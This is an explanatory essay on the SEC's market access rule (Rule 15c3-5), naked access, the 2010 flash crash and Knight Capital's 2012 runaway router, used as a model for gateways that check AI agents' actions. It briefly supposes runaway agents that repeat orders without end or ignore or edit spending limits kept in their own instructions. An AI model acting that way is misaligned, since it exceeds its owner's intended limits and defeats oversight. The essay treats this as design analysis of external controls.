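# Pre-trade risk checks and the market access rule as a model for AI agent gateways

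## Orders, brokers, AI agents and gateways: the background

A pre-trade check is an automatic test that an order to buy or sell securities must pass before it goes to a market. Brokers in the United States have had to run these checks on their customers' orders and their own since 2011. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, adopted the requirement in November 2010 as Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Before then, some trading firms sent orders to exchanges under a broker's identity without the broker checking them first, a practice called naked access. The rule is relevant to AI agents, software that acts on someone's behalf, because an agent can also send thousands of instructions before anyone looks at them, and a mandatory checkpoint might limit the damage if the agent malfunctions.

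### From customer to trading venue

When someone taps "buy" in a brokerage app, the order goes over the internet to the broker rather than directly to a stock exchange. The broker then decides where to send it, as the SEC's investor guide *Executing an Order* explains. (Regulators write "broker-dealer" because the same registered firm may trade for customers and for itself.) In a report on the trading of early 2021, SEC staff listed the usual destinations as a national securities exchange, an alternative trading system (ATS), which matches orders outside the exchanges, or a market maker that trades off-exchange. Exchanges and ATSs are the trading venues relevant to the market access rule.

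Customers generally need a broker to reach a trading venue. Only broker-dealers may be members of exchanges, and they make up most of the subscribers to ATSs, as the SEC (2010) noted when it proposed the rule. A member trades under a market participant identifier (MPID), a four-character code assigned to the firm by the venue or the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, according to the data vendor Databento's glossary entry *MPID*. The SEC (2010) called the MPID a "special pass" in its press release on the rule. A customer who uses a broker's MPID can send orders to the venue electronically, and those orders appear there under the broker's identifier.

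A broker is responsible for every order sent under its market participant identifier (MPID). The SEC (2010), in the release that adopted the rule, made no exception for orders that a customer's computer generates and sends without the broker's involvement. This is partly because the broker is the party that the venue has admitted and that the venue's rules govern. The other reason, which Carol Clark describes in the Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), is financial. Trades settle through a clearinghouse, whose members are financially responsible for their customers' trades. The clearinghouse requires its members to post collateral and pay into a pool that covers losses if one of them fails, but it leaves them to monitor their own customers.

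In 2009, Southwest Securities announced a quarterly loss of $6.3 million after another broker traded through it and far exceeded its credit limits. The exchange sent Southwest alerts during the day, but Southwest did not react in time and the trading continued until the close. The SEC cited the case, from press reports, to show how weak controls on market access can hurt the broker that provides the access. The case also shows that information that arrives after a trade helps only if somebody acts on it quickly.

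### Four kinds of access

In ordinary brokerage, the customer gives the broker an order and the broker handles the rest. With direct market access, the customer enters the order electronically under the broker's market participant identifier (MPID), and the order passes through the broker's trading systems, where the broker can check its price and size. With sponsored access, the order bypasses those systems and goes directly to the venue, sometimes over a third party's technology. It may still pass through filters on the way. Sponsored access with no filters is called naked or unfiltered access.

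In *Land of Sponsored Access*, Sang Lee of Aite Group, a Boston consultancy, compared the delays under each arrangement. The table shows Lee's industry averages for around the end of 2009. A millisecond is a thousandth of a second, and a microsecond is a millionth.

| Arrangement | Route of the order | Check before the venue | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary brokerage | Customer to broker, who picks the venue | The broker's | No figure |
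| Direct market access | Through the broker's trading systems | The broker's | 4 to 8 milliseconds |
| Sponsored access, filtered | Past the broker's trading systems | Some, such as price and quantity limits | 550 to 750 microseconds |
| Naked access | Past the broker's trading systems | None | 250 to 350 microseconds |

People used the terms for market access inconsistently at the time. The Chicago Fed reported that "direct market access" in futures markets meant what stock traders called naked access, and the SEC used "direct market access" and "sponsored access" in its press release as two names for one arrangement. A 2009 defense of direct access may therefore refer to a route with full checks or one with none.

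### Why firms wanted no checks

Speed mattered to trading firms because when a firm has offered to buy a share at $20 and the market falls, a faster trader can sell to it at the old price until its cancellation reaches the venue. Firms put their servers beside the exchanges' computers for the same reason, since every 100 miles of distance added roughly a millisecond. Lee estimated that the usual set of pre-trade checks took about 125 microseconds, or five to ten microseconds per check. That is only about a third of the difference in delay between filtered and naked access in his figures. The rest presumably came from the equipment and connections that filtering added.

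The SEC also listed lower operating costs, commissions and exchange fees among the attractions. Lee added that small firms could use a sponsor to get the volume discounts that exchanges gave their busiest members. Filtered access cost more, so a broker that checked its customers' orders risked losing those customers to a broker that did not. Some customers also wanted to keep their strategies secret, which was easier if their orders never passed through the broker's systems.

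Aite Group estimated at the end of 2009 that firms with naked access did 38% of all US stock trading, up from 9% in 2005, Spicer reported for Reuters in *"Naked access" now 38 pct of U.S. trading*. Sponsored access of all kinds made up half of US volume. Wedbush Morgan and Penson Financial offered naked access, while JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs offered only filtered access. Europe did not allow naked access at all. The 38% is an informed estimate based on information from venues, brokers, vendors and trading firms, along with Aite's own guesses. It covers firms that had naked access, but some of their orders may still have been checked. SEC commissioner Aguilar (2010) left out this distinction in *Assuring Securities Markets that are Fair, Transparent and Efficient*, when he said in January 2010 that unfiltered access accounted for about 38% of trading volume.

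In Lee's account, its defenders argued that brokers vetted the firms they sponsored, that those firms ran sophisticated checks of their own within limits the broker had set, and that the broker received copies of trades afterwards. They also objected that many high-speed strategies post large numbers of orders and cancel most of them, and that a filter built to catch typing errors would often reject such orders by mistake. The SEC was unpersuaded. It understood that some brokers relied only on a customer's assurance, and such a broker might not know what was happening under its own MPID and would be unable to stop it.

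Its worked example shows how little time a broker would have to stop a malfunctioning algorithm. If the algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, in two minutes it sends 120,000 orders with a notional value (price multiplied by quantity) of $720 million. Real cases were smaller but showed the same danger. A Chicago Fed letter repeated a story that the head of the exchange Eurex had told at an industry conference, about a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003 after an employee who had nothing to do with its algorithms switched one on. The firm reportedly took 47 minutes to find out and telephone its clearing bank, which had noticed nothing. The letter also described how the futures broker MF Global lost $141.5 million through a rogue trader in February 2008, after it had removed trading limits from its systems to make them faster.

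Some of the accidents that the SEC collected had causes other than naked access. In December 2005 a trader at Mizuho Securities in Tokyo meant to sell one share for 610,000 yen and instead offered 610,000 shares at one yen each. The mistake happened on the broker's own desk, and the exchange's rules did not allow the trade to be undone. Any filter that compared the order with the quoted price would have rejected it. Cases like this help explain why the SEC wrote a rule for all of a broker's orders, not only those from sponsored customers.

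An AI agent's owner would share only part of the motive. Saving microseconds hardly matters for an agent built on a language model, which commonly needs a second or more to compose an action, so a check of a few milliseconds would add little delay. Cost and secrecy could still tempt people to go around a gateway. So could the defenders' technical complaint, because users have a standing reason to switch off a filter that keeps refusing legitimate actions.

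### From proposal to rule, with a crash in between

Exchanges had already tried to deal with the problem. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA's predecessor had issued guidance, most of it advisory, and Nasdaq had just won approval for a rule that required brokers to set controls on the access they sold. The SEC thought a rule at one exchange was too narrow, since orders could go to another. On 13 January 2010 it proposed a rule for the whole market and took comments until late March.

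MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carried an edited summary of findings on the crash of 6 May 2010 by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. At 2:32 p.m., in a market already nervous about Greek debt, a mutual fund company started an automatic program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 stock index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Its heavy selling triggered trading by other automated traders, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using manual trading and algorithms that took account of price.

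The Dow Jones index lost nearly 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. More than 20,000 trades in individual stocks took place at prices 60% or more away from their level minutes before, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled these trades. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's systems automatically triggered a five-second trading pause, which stopped the fall in the futures. CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit".

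The crash made the proposal more urgent, but it was weak evidence about naked access, which does not appear in the summary of the findings. The contracts were futures, which the SEC's rule did not cover, and the fund company had meant to sell them. SEC chairman Schapiro (2010), in *Opening Statement at the SEC Open Meeting*, cited the day to make a more general point, that trouble in one market can rapidly spread to others. The crash also shows a limit of any checkpoint that tests orders one at a time. A program that sells in modest slices, for an owner who can afford the whole sale, could pass every test of size and credit and still do harm because of how fast it sells and how other programs respond.

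The SEC received 47 comment letters on the proposal, nearly all supporting its aim, and kept it largely intact. The commissioners adopted the rule unanimously on 3 November 2010, and brokers had until 14 July 2011 to comply. Knight Capital's trading disaster in August 2012, which breached the rule, came more than a year after that deadline, so it could not have prompted the rule.

### Agents, gateways and runaway agents

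An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as placing orders, making payments, sending messages or running software commands. An agent gateway is a service that sits between the agent and the systems it acts on and can block an action before it takes effect.

Suppose a dental practice asks an agent to keep it supplied with gloves. The agent picks a supplier and writes an order for 20 boxes at $9 each, $180 in all. It does not have the practice's card number, so it sends the order to the gateway. The gateway checks that the supplier is on the practice's list, that the order is under the $300 limit, that the week's total is still under $1,000, and that no identical order has gone out that day. It then adds the card details and forwards the order. That night the supplier's confirmation does not arrive, so the agent assumes the order was lost and resends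 it once a minute for eight hours. The gateway refuses every repeat. If the agent had held the card number itself, it might have placed 480 more orders, costing $86,400, with each one well under the $300 limit.

A runaway agent both acts beyond what its owner intended and does so faster than people notice and stop it. An agent that buys the wrong gloves once has only made a mistake, which the practice can fix by sending them back. The agent that reorders all night is a runaway, and so was the algorithm that ruined the trading firm in 2003, although it used no AI model.

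In the dental practice, the gateway corresponds to the broker and the card number to the MPID, because the supplier sees the practice's name whoever or whatever wrote the order. An agent that holds the card and has its spending limit only in its own instructions resembles the customer with naked access. Schapiro's warning about the dangers that arise when a customer "is allowed to police itself" fits that agent well.

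Two differences weaken the comparison. First, every order on an exchange has a price and a quantity, so a computer can add up exposure in dollars, whereas a deleted file or an email to the wrong person has no obvious dollar value. Second, the law already allowed only brokers to join an exchange, so the SEC could put the duty to check orders on the brokers through whom those orders had to pass, whereas an online shop or a mail server takes requests from almost anyone.

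Could mandatory gateways contain the damage from a runaway AI agent by enforcing limits like those US brokers must apply to orders? And how far does the answer for securities markets hold when the agent buys, sends or changes things elsewhere?

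## Rule 15c3-5: the checks a broker must run before an order is sent

Rule 15c3-5 applies to every broker with market access, meaning one that can send orders directly to a trading venue because it belongs to an exchange or subscribes to an alternative trading system (ATS). The SEC counted about 1,375 such brokers in 2010, out of about 5,200 registered in the United States. Brokers with market access must check every order that goes out under their market participant identifier (MPID), including orders from ordinary customers and from their own trading desks. The rule covers stocks, options, exchange-traded funds, bonds and any other securities that trade on an exchange or ATS.

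Under the SEC's January 2010 proposal, orders from subscribers to an alternative trading system (ATS) who are not brokers would have reached the ATS without passing any broker's checks. Nine commenters addressed this, and none wanted to leave these subscribers out. The SEC decided that the ATS operator, which is itself a broker, must check their orders.

The rule also reduced duplicate checks. Exchanges use brokers to forward orders to other venues that show a better price. Because these orders have already passed one broker's checks, the forwarding broker only has to run the filters for erroneous orders. Together, the two changes mean that each order passes one full set of checks, whether it goes to a venue directly or is forwarded there.

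Paragraphs (b) to (e) of the rule contain the duties themselves.

| Paragraph | What the broker must do |
|---|---|
| (b) | Set up, document and maintain controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access |
| (c)(1)(i) | Reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds |
| (c)(1)(ii) | Reject orders with unreasonable prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates |
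| (c)(2)(i) | Block orders that fail legal requirements that apply before an order is entered |
| (c)(2)(ii) | Block orders in securities that the broker or customer may not trade |
| (c)(2)(iii) | Let only approved people and accounts use the trading systems |
| (c)(2)(iv) | Make sure that its surveillance staff get immediate reports of executed trades |
| (d) | Keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control |
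| (e) | Review the checks regularly, and have its chief executive certify them every year |

### Credit and capital thresholds

A credit threshold is the largest total exposure a broker lets one customer build up. A capital threshold is the equivalent limit on the broker's own trading. The broker sets both in advance, and its system must automatically reject any order that would exceed them. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower limits, such as on one industry or stock. The SEC expected brokers to examine a customer's business, finances and trading patterns before choosing a threshold, record the decision, and change the threshold when it no longer fits.

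The SEC told brokers to count orders against a customer's threshold when the orders are entered, whether or not anyone has traded against them. Goldman Sachs had suggested counting only executed trades, so that a broker would block new orders and cancel open ones once a customer's trades had exceeded the threshold. The SEC rejected this because exposure can build up too quickly.

Counting every open order in full would be too strict for high-speed firms that cancel most of their orders, because the total value of their orders can be many times what they ever buy or sell. The SEC therefore let brokers discount open orders according to the likelihood that they will execute, as long as the broker uses a reasonable model and keeps checking the model's accuracy. In its simplest form, the calculation would be:

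exposure = value of executed trades + (share of orders that usually execute × value of open orders)

Suppose a customer with a $1,000,000 threshold has bought $400,000 of stock and has open buy orders for another $2,000,000. If 10% of its orders usually execute, the open orders count as $200,000. The customer's exposure is then $600,000, and it can send more orders. Without the discount its exposure would be $2,400,000, and the broker would have had to reject most of the open orders.

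The 10% is risky because it comes from normal days. If the price falls sharply and all the customer's open orders are filled, the customer will have bought $2,400,000 of stock, more than twice its limit, although every order passed the check. The broker can reject the customer's next order, but it would have to cancel the orders already at the venue to stop them from being filled, and paragraph (c)(1)(i) deals only with rejecting orders. The SEC merely suggested that brokers might set up warnings for when a customer approaches its threshold.

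The same choice arises with an AI agent that books hotel rooms. If the gateway counted only the charges on the owner's card, the agent might make hundreds of bookings before the first charge appeared, so the gateway would have to count each booking when the agent requests it. Discounting these requests would be hard to justify, since most bookings go through.

### Splitting a limit between venues

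BIDS Trading, which runs an alternative trading system, wanted brokers to be able to set a customer's limits market by market. The SEC agreed, provided the separate limits add up to no more than the customer's total limit. In its example, a broker may split a customer's $1,000,000 limit into $200,000 at each of five venues. If the customer uses up its $200,000 at one venue and sends nothing to the other four, the broker must still reject the customer's next order there and cannot move the unused $800,000 to that venue.

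A check that covers one venue has no information about the customer's orders on the others. If the broker allowed $1,000,000 at each of five venues, the customer could build up $5,000,000. The only safe assumption is that the customer has already used its full limit everywhere else, even if this seems wasteful. A broker that counts all of a customer's orders in one place avoids this problem, but every order must then pass through that place or at least update its count.

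The owner of an AI agent would face the same problem. If the agent can pay through five separate services and the owner sets a $1,000 limit on each, the agent can spend $5,000 in total. To keep the total to $1,000, the owner must either lower each limit to $200 or send all the agent's payments through one gateway.

### How long a threshold takes to stop a runaway algorithm

The SEC's example of a malfunctioning algorithm, which enters $720 million of orders in two minutes, also shows how quickly a threshold would stop it. At 1,000 orders a second, each worth $6,000, the total grows by $6 million a second. If the customer starts with no exposure and the broker counts every order in full, the time until the broker's system blocks the next order is:

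time to block = threshold ÷ $6 million a second

| Threshold | Time to block | Orders that get through |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.17 seconds | 166 |
| $30 million | 5 seconds | 5,000 |
| $360 million | 1 minute | 60,000 |
| $720 million | 2 minutes | 120,000 |

The check has to be automatic because no person could notice the problem and react within five seconds. Even then, a malfunctioning algorithm can keep trading until it reaches the threshold, so a higher limit gives the customer less protection. The loss can be much smaller than the threshold, because the customer still owns the stock it bought by mistake. If it buys $30 million of stock and sells at prices 2% lower, it loses $600,000.

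If the broker's model discounted open orders to 10% of their value and none of them executed, the $30 million threshold would stop the algorithm only after 50 seconds, with $300 million of orders waiting at the venue. Executed orders count in full, so if every order executed immediately, the algorithm would still stop after about five seconds.

The formula also works for slower systems. The dental practice's agent, for example, resends a $180 order for gloves every minute. If a weekly limit of $1,000 were the only check, the gateway would let five orders through and refuse the sixth, five minutes after the first. The practice would still have too many gloves, but it would have spent $900 instead of $86,400.

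### Price, size and duplicate filters

Paragraph (c)(1)(ii) covers orders that look like mistakes, even if the customer can afford them. In the SEC's example, a trader means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a credit threshold would treat them the same. A filter that compares the order's price with the current quote would reject the mistaken one. NYSE Arca and Nasdaq already had similar price limits for market orders, which trade at the best available price.

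The broker may check orders one at a time or over a short period. Checking over a period matters most for a runaway algorithm, because each of its orders may look normal. In the SEC's example, an order for 300 shares at $20 has nothing wrong with it. Suppose the algorithm sends 1,000 of these orders a second. A filter that allows 50 identical orders a second would stop it after a twentieth of a second and $300,000 of orders, whereas a $30 million threshold would take five seconds.

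Deciding what counts as a duplicate order is difficult. The New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to drop the duplicate-order requirement or let brokers apply reasonable standards based on each customer's activity. SIFMA, the main trade association for securities firms, warned that brokers might reject real orders that only looked like repeats. The SEC kept the requirement but told brokers to consider each customer's type, trading patterns and past orders. It expected a filter for a high-speed trading firm to be less strict than one for individual investors.

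This is sensible for day-to-day trading, but it makes the filter loosest for the customers whose algorithms can do the most damage in a second. An AI agent that shops or sends messages would usually be easier to check, because its owner rarely wants it to do exactly the same thing 50 times. Exceptions would include an agent that sends the same invitation to every member of a club.

### Legal checks, authorized users and trade reports

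Brokers must also check that each order meets the legal requirements that apply before it is sent. For example, when a customer sells short, it sells shares that it has borrowed or still has to borrow, and the broker generally has to make sure beforehand that the shares are available. Other checks cover trading halts and the exchanges' rules for special order types. A broker's system must automatically block options orders if the broker is not qualified to trade options, and must block a customer's orders in any stock the broker has to keep that customer from trading.

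Several firms worried that this paragraph would create new legal duties. The SEC replied that the paragraph covered only duties that brokers already had in connection with market access, and that its content would change as other laws and rules changed. The rule newly required brokers to have a system that could meet those duties at high speed.

Only people and accounts that the broker has approved may use the trading systems. The SEC expected brokers to vet these people, keep the equipment physically secure and verify users' identities. It hoped this would reduce errors as well as malicious trading, because only trained staff could enter orders. Such a control might have saved the firm that failed in 2003 after the wrong employee switched on an algorithm.

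Finally, the broker's surveillance staff must receive a report as soon as a trade executes, and the SEC expected the broker to be able to tell which customer made the trade. The reports let staff see the broker's actual exposure and stop suspicious trading. Staff must investigate possible fraud or manipulation within a reasonable time rather than immediately.

Investment funds and other commenters feared that the broker's own traders might learn their strategies from these reports. The SEC answered that only surveillance staff needed to see the reports and that brokers already had a legal duty to prevent misuse of such information. It cited a 2009 case against Merrill Lynch, whose weak policies had allowed day traders to trade ahead of its institutional customers' orders. A gateway for AI agents would raise a similar concern, because its operator would see everything an agent buys and sends.

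### Direct and exclusive control

Some brokers had relied on their customers, or on companies that supplied trading technology, to set up and run the checks. Paragraph (d) ended this by putting the checks under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The SEC explained that the broker's own staff must be able to watch the checks working in real time, and that nobody else may be able to adjust them. If a customer wants a higher limit during the day, only the broker can grant it.

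A broker can hire an outside company to design, build and maintain the risk-check system, and the equipment can sit in that company's building. The supplier can also be an exchange, an alternative trading system (ATS) or another broker. It may change a setting for the broker, but only on a specific instruction each time. The broker must investigate whether the technology works. Deutsche Bank asked whether a broker could rely on an exchange's description of its own system unless a problem came up, and the SEC said no.

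The supplier must also be independent of the customer, which was one of the more disputed requirements of the rule. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, argued that customers' technology could be just as effective, and that banning it might slow customers' orders and give the broker's own traders an advantage. Lime Brokerage suggested that a broker might buy a customer's system, disable the customer's access to it and use it to check the customer. Fortis, a clearing bank, passed on a warning that slower, independent systems "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders.

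The SEC accepted that some customers had good systems, but it would not let a broker rely on one that the customer had designed, built or maintained, because the customer would then be policing itself. It also said it would look beyond formal ownership when judging whether a supplier is independent of the customer. A supplier that has a significant business relationship with the customer may not qualify, and the customer's assurance that the supplier is independent is not enough. Customers can still run stricter checks of their own before their orders reach the broker.

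The rule is this strict because the people who want to trade also want high limits. A similar problem can arise with an AI agent, even if the agent doesn't want anything. If a limit is in the agent's own instructions, or in a file it can edit, the malfunction that makes it overspend may also make it ignore or change the limit. A separate gateway would avoid that. It is less clear that the company that built the agent should be barred from building the gateway too, since it may know best how the agent fails. The SEC's answer suggests that the company should at least not set the limits.

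### When another broker may run some of the checks

Orders often pass through more than one broker. A small broker may deal with the customer but use a larger one to reach the exchanges, and the larger broker may not know who the customer is. Several firms told the SEC that the small broker was better placed to run some of the checks. FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange wanted the broker whose MPID was on the order to remain responsible. The exchange said it could not be expected to find out who was behind each order before deciding which broker to call.

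The SEC settled on a limited exception. A broker may hand control of specific legal checks in paragraph (c)(2) to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if this second broker has better access to the final customer and can therefore run the checks more effectively. Examples are checking whether the final customer may trade a certain stock and watching its account for manipulation. The first broker might see only the combined trades of all the second broker's customers, which would make manipulation hard to spot.

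The two firms need a written contract, and the larger broker must first investigate whether the smaller one can do the job. It must also keep reviewing the smaller broker's work, and it remains responsible if something goes wrong. The exception does not cover the credit and capital thresholds or the filters for erroneous orders, so the broker with market access always controls those itself.

In April 2014 SEC staff published answers to 19 common questions about the rule. According to the National Law Review, one answer was that a broker can hand over these legal checks to another broker only if that broker is not trading for its own account. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) describes the answers as the views of staff, which the commission had neither approved nor disapproved.

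### Why brokers and not venues

Several firms thought exchanges and ATSs should run at least some of the checks. Pershing, Penson, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and others argued that a venue was best placed to catch erroneous orders and to enforce its own rules on trading halts and special order types. A check at the venue would also treat every order the same way, whichever broker sent it. Newedge, a futures and securities broker, thought it fairer to share the work among everyone who profits from trading. Several exchanges already offered such checks.

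The SEC replied that the venues' checks were useful. Brokers could use them as part of their own systems, and venues could add more, but responsibility would stay with brokers "in the first instance". Its reasons, given elsewhere in the same document, are that the broker is liable for every order under its MPID and is the first to lose money if a customer cannot pay.

The example of the five venues gives another reason. A venue can check whether an order's price is far from the market, but it cannot tell how much a customer has bought elsewhere. Only the broker can add up the total, and only for orders the customer sends through it. Price checks therefore work well at the venue, while credit limits work better at the broker. The commenters had a good case for price checks at the venue, and the SEC's answer allowed for two layers of price checks without requiring both.

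Outside finance, the shops and websites an agent deals with are like trading venues in that each would see only its own part of the agent's activity. If a runaway agent placed one order with each of 500 shops, no shop would have reason to be suspicious, but a gateway that handled all the orders could block the rest after the first few.

### What "reasonably designed" leaves to the broker

The rule sets no numerical limits on an order's size, its price's distance from the market or a customer's credit. The broker must choose limits that are "reasonably designed" to meet the rule's aims. The SEC stressed repeatedly that the same checks would not suit every broker. One that serves individual investors, for example, may need different checks from one that serves high-speed traders. The American Bar Association had asked for this flexibility so that the rule would not overburden small brokers.

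The rule's flexibility also worried Deutsche Bank, which thought the SEC could later find a broker in violation for not setting separate limits by industry or stock. Investment Technology Group, a broker, doubted that such limits were necessary if there was already a limit on the total, while Goldman Sachs supported them. The SEC kept the requirement but let each broker decide when separate limits were appropriate. It added that the checks in the rule were a minimum and that some brokers might need more.

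The SEC probably could not have written specific limits into the rule. A limit high enough for a large pension fund would be useless for a retired teacher's account, and one low enough for the teacher would stop the fund from trading. The limits would also have needed constant updating. But because the rule omits them, a broker can have every required check and still set the limits so high that they rarely stop anything. In the SEC's runaway example, a working check with a $720 million threshold would take two minutes to act.

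Brokers have some reason to limit what a customer can lose, because they may have to cover the losses. They have less reason to care whether the customer's orders disrupt prices for everyone else, and they earn commissions from customers who prefer high limits. The rule relies on regulators to examine brokers' choices and punish unreasonable ones, often after something has gone wrong.

A rule for AI agents would probably need similar flexibility, since a company buying steel and a family buying groceries need different spending limits. But an agent's owner may be less able than a broker to judge what limit is reasonable, and there may be nobody to review the choice.

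### Annual review and the chief executive's signature

Paragraph (e) requires a broker to have a system for regularly reviewing its checks and promptly fixing problems. At least once a year, the broker must review its market access business under written procedures and keep a record of the review. Its chief executive, or an equivalent officer, must then certify that the checks comply with the rule and that the review took place. Brokers keep these certificates in their records, and examiners can ask to see them. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, the certificate is based on periodic testing of the checks.

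Some commenters thought the chief executive's signature was an unnecessary burden, partly because FINRA already required a yearly certificate about brokers' supervision. Others wanted the chief risk officer, the chief compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead. Lek Securities said a chief executive was unlikely to be an expert on computerized risk checks and would have to hire a consultant, which it thought might cost $500,000 to $1 million a year.

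The SEC wanted the most senior person to be responsible and thought the requirement would get managers and compliance staff to talk to each other. It allowed brokers to put both certificates in one document. It assumed that specialists would do most of the work and that the chief executive would need about five hours a year. It valued a chief executive's time at $4,055 an hour, so those five hours made up more than half of the $34,800 it estimated for a broker's yearly legal and compliance costs.

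A chief executive cannot test a trading system in five hours, so the signature depends on the quality of other people's work. Its main value is that the chief executive cannot easily claim afterwards that someone else was responsible for the checks.

### Objections to the scope, the cost and the delay

The Chicago Board Options Exchange, a New York traders' association and the American Bar Association thought the rule went too far. They argued that naked access was the main danger, so there was less reason to regulate brokers that already checked their customers' orders or traded for themselves. Fortis and the Managed Funds Association wanted the rule to cover brokers' own trading as well, so that brokers would not have an advantage over their customers. Wedbush, which had offered naked access, argued that if every order had to pass certain filters, no firm would gain speed by avoiding them.

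The SEC applied the rule to everyone because computers malfunction and people make typing errors in all kinds of trading. It expected brokers with careful systems to notice little difference, and it based its cost estimate on this. It assumed that 5% of brokers would have to build a system from scratch, which would take one or two people about three months and cost around $270,000. The other 95% would need about two weeks of work on their existing systems, costing around $40,000.

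| SEC's estimate | Average per broker | All 1,375 brokers |
|---|---|---|
| First-year technology | $51,000 | $70.1 million |
| First-year legal and compliance work | $32,200 | $44.3 million |
| Yearly technology | $47,300 | $65.0 million |
| Yearly legal and compliance work | $34,800 | $47.9 million |

Brokers gave much higher figures than the SEC. Pershing expected to spend $500,000 to $1 million a year on technology, and Wedbush more than $2 million. Lek Securities thought compliance would cost 10 to 20 times the SEC's estimate, and that market data for hundreds of thousands of securities alone would cost more than the SEC had allowed for. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers were already close to full compliance. Both sides may have been right, since a few large brokers could spend millions while most spent little. But the firms that complained had an interest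 in giving high estimates, and the SEC's figures came largely from conversations with people in the industry.

The checks also delay orders, and the SEC did not estimate how much that delay would cost firms. Jane Street, a trading firm, warned that smaller brokers would be unable to compete with larger rivals without sponsored access. The American Bar Association wrote that some small firms' algorithms would no longer work because sending orders through a broker's checks would take too long.

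The SEC largely conceded these points. It acknowledged that the rule would probably slow orders down, might reduce trading and could drive some small brokers to merge. It judged that the protection justified these effects, and noted that no broker, large or small, could offer unfiltered access any longer. The SEC had to rely on judgment because nobody could know in 2010 how much trading the rule would discourage or how many accidents it would prevent.

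### The compliance dates of 2011

The SEC kept the original deadline of 14 July 2011 for only part of the rule. SIFMA and two other industry groups had asked for more time that spring, and the SEC granted some of it in a notice in the Federal Register (2011) that took effect two weeks before the deadline.

| Date | What brokers had to have in place |
|---|---|
| 14 July 2011 | Price, size and duplicate filters, legal checks, control and review, for stocks, options and other securities apart from bonds and similar debt |
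| 30 November 2011 | Credit and capital thresholds for all securities, and every part of the rule for bonds and similar debt |

The groups' reasons cast doubt on the SEC's cost estimate, which less than a year earlier had assumed that most brokers were nearly compliant. The groups explained that many brokers did not yet have the credit and capital checks the rule required, and that developing them could be complicated. In bond trading, firms had generally not used pre-trade checks at all. The groups had a reason to exaggerate, but the SEC accepted their account, and the Federal Register notice describes these as activities where such checks "may not be widespread".

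For four and a half months, a broker had to reject a stock order with an absurd price but did not yet have to stop a customer from spending far too much through ordinary-looking orders. By December 2011, brokers had to do both.

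## Knight Capital, August 2012: a limit not connected to the order flow

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital accidentally bought and sold billions of dollars of stock. Every part of the market access rule had applied to it for eight months. Knight was one of the largest brokers in the United States and generally accounted for about 10% of trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, counting both its customers' orders and its own, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight later settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested them.

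### The old code in the router

The accident began in SMARS, the program that sent many of Knight's orders to trading venues. SMARS received parent orders from another part of Knight's platform and split each one into smaller child orders for the venues. For a parent order of 1,000 shares, it might send child orders of 300, 300 and 400 shares to three venues. A router like this needs a running count of the shares traded so that it stops at 1,000.

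Power Peg, an old function inside SMARS, once had such a count. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the SMARS code. This left Power Peg unable to detect when a parent order was full, and Knight did not retest it, so nobody noticed the fault.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for individual investors' orders due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers wrote new SMARS code to replace Power Peg. To switch the new code on, they reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker in the software, that had once switched on Power Peg. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg was gone from every server.

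SMARS ran on eight servers. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

### Forty-five minutes on 1 August

The first signs came before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., SMARS began processing some orders for early trading, and an internal system began emailing a group of Knight's staff messages that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. To understand them, staff would also have needed to know what Power Peg was, and Knight had stopped using it nine years earlier.

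When trading opened at 9:30, flagged orders reached the eighth server, and Power Peg began sending child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but it did not send this information to SMARS. Power Peg processed 212 parent orders from customers. In about 45 minutes, these led to over 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares, an average of about 19,000 executions per customer order.

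Knight left the problem mainly to its technology staff, who looked for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse because incoming orders still carried the flag, which activated Power Peg on those servers too once the new code was gone.

In *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No 'Off' Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive said the exchange contacted Knight about the problem within minutes of the opening. Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to their managers. According to a press report based on unnamed sources and quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), the exchange first called at about 9:35 and had to call several times before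 it decided to shut Knight off. If that is right, the orders continued for up to 40 minutes after the first call.

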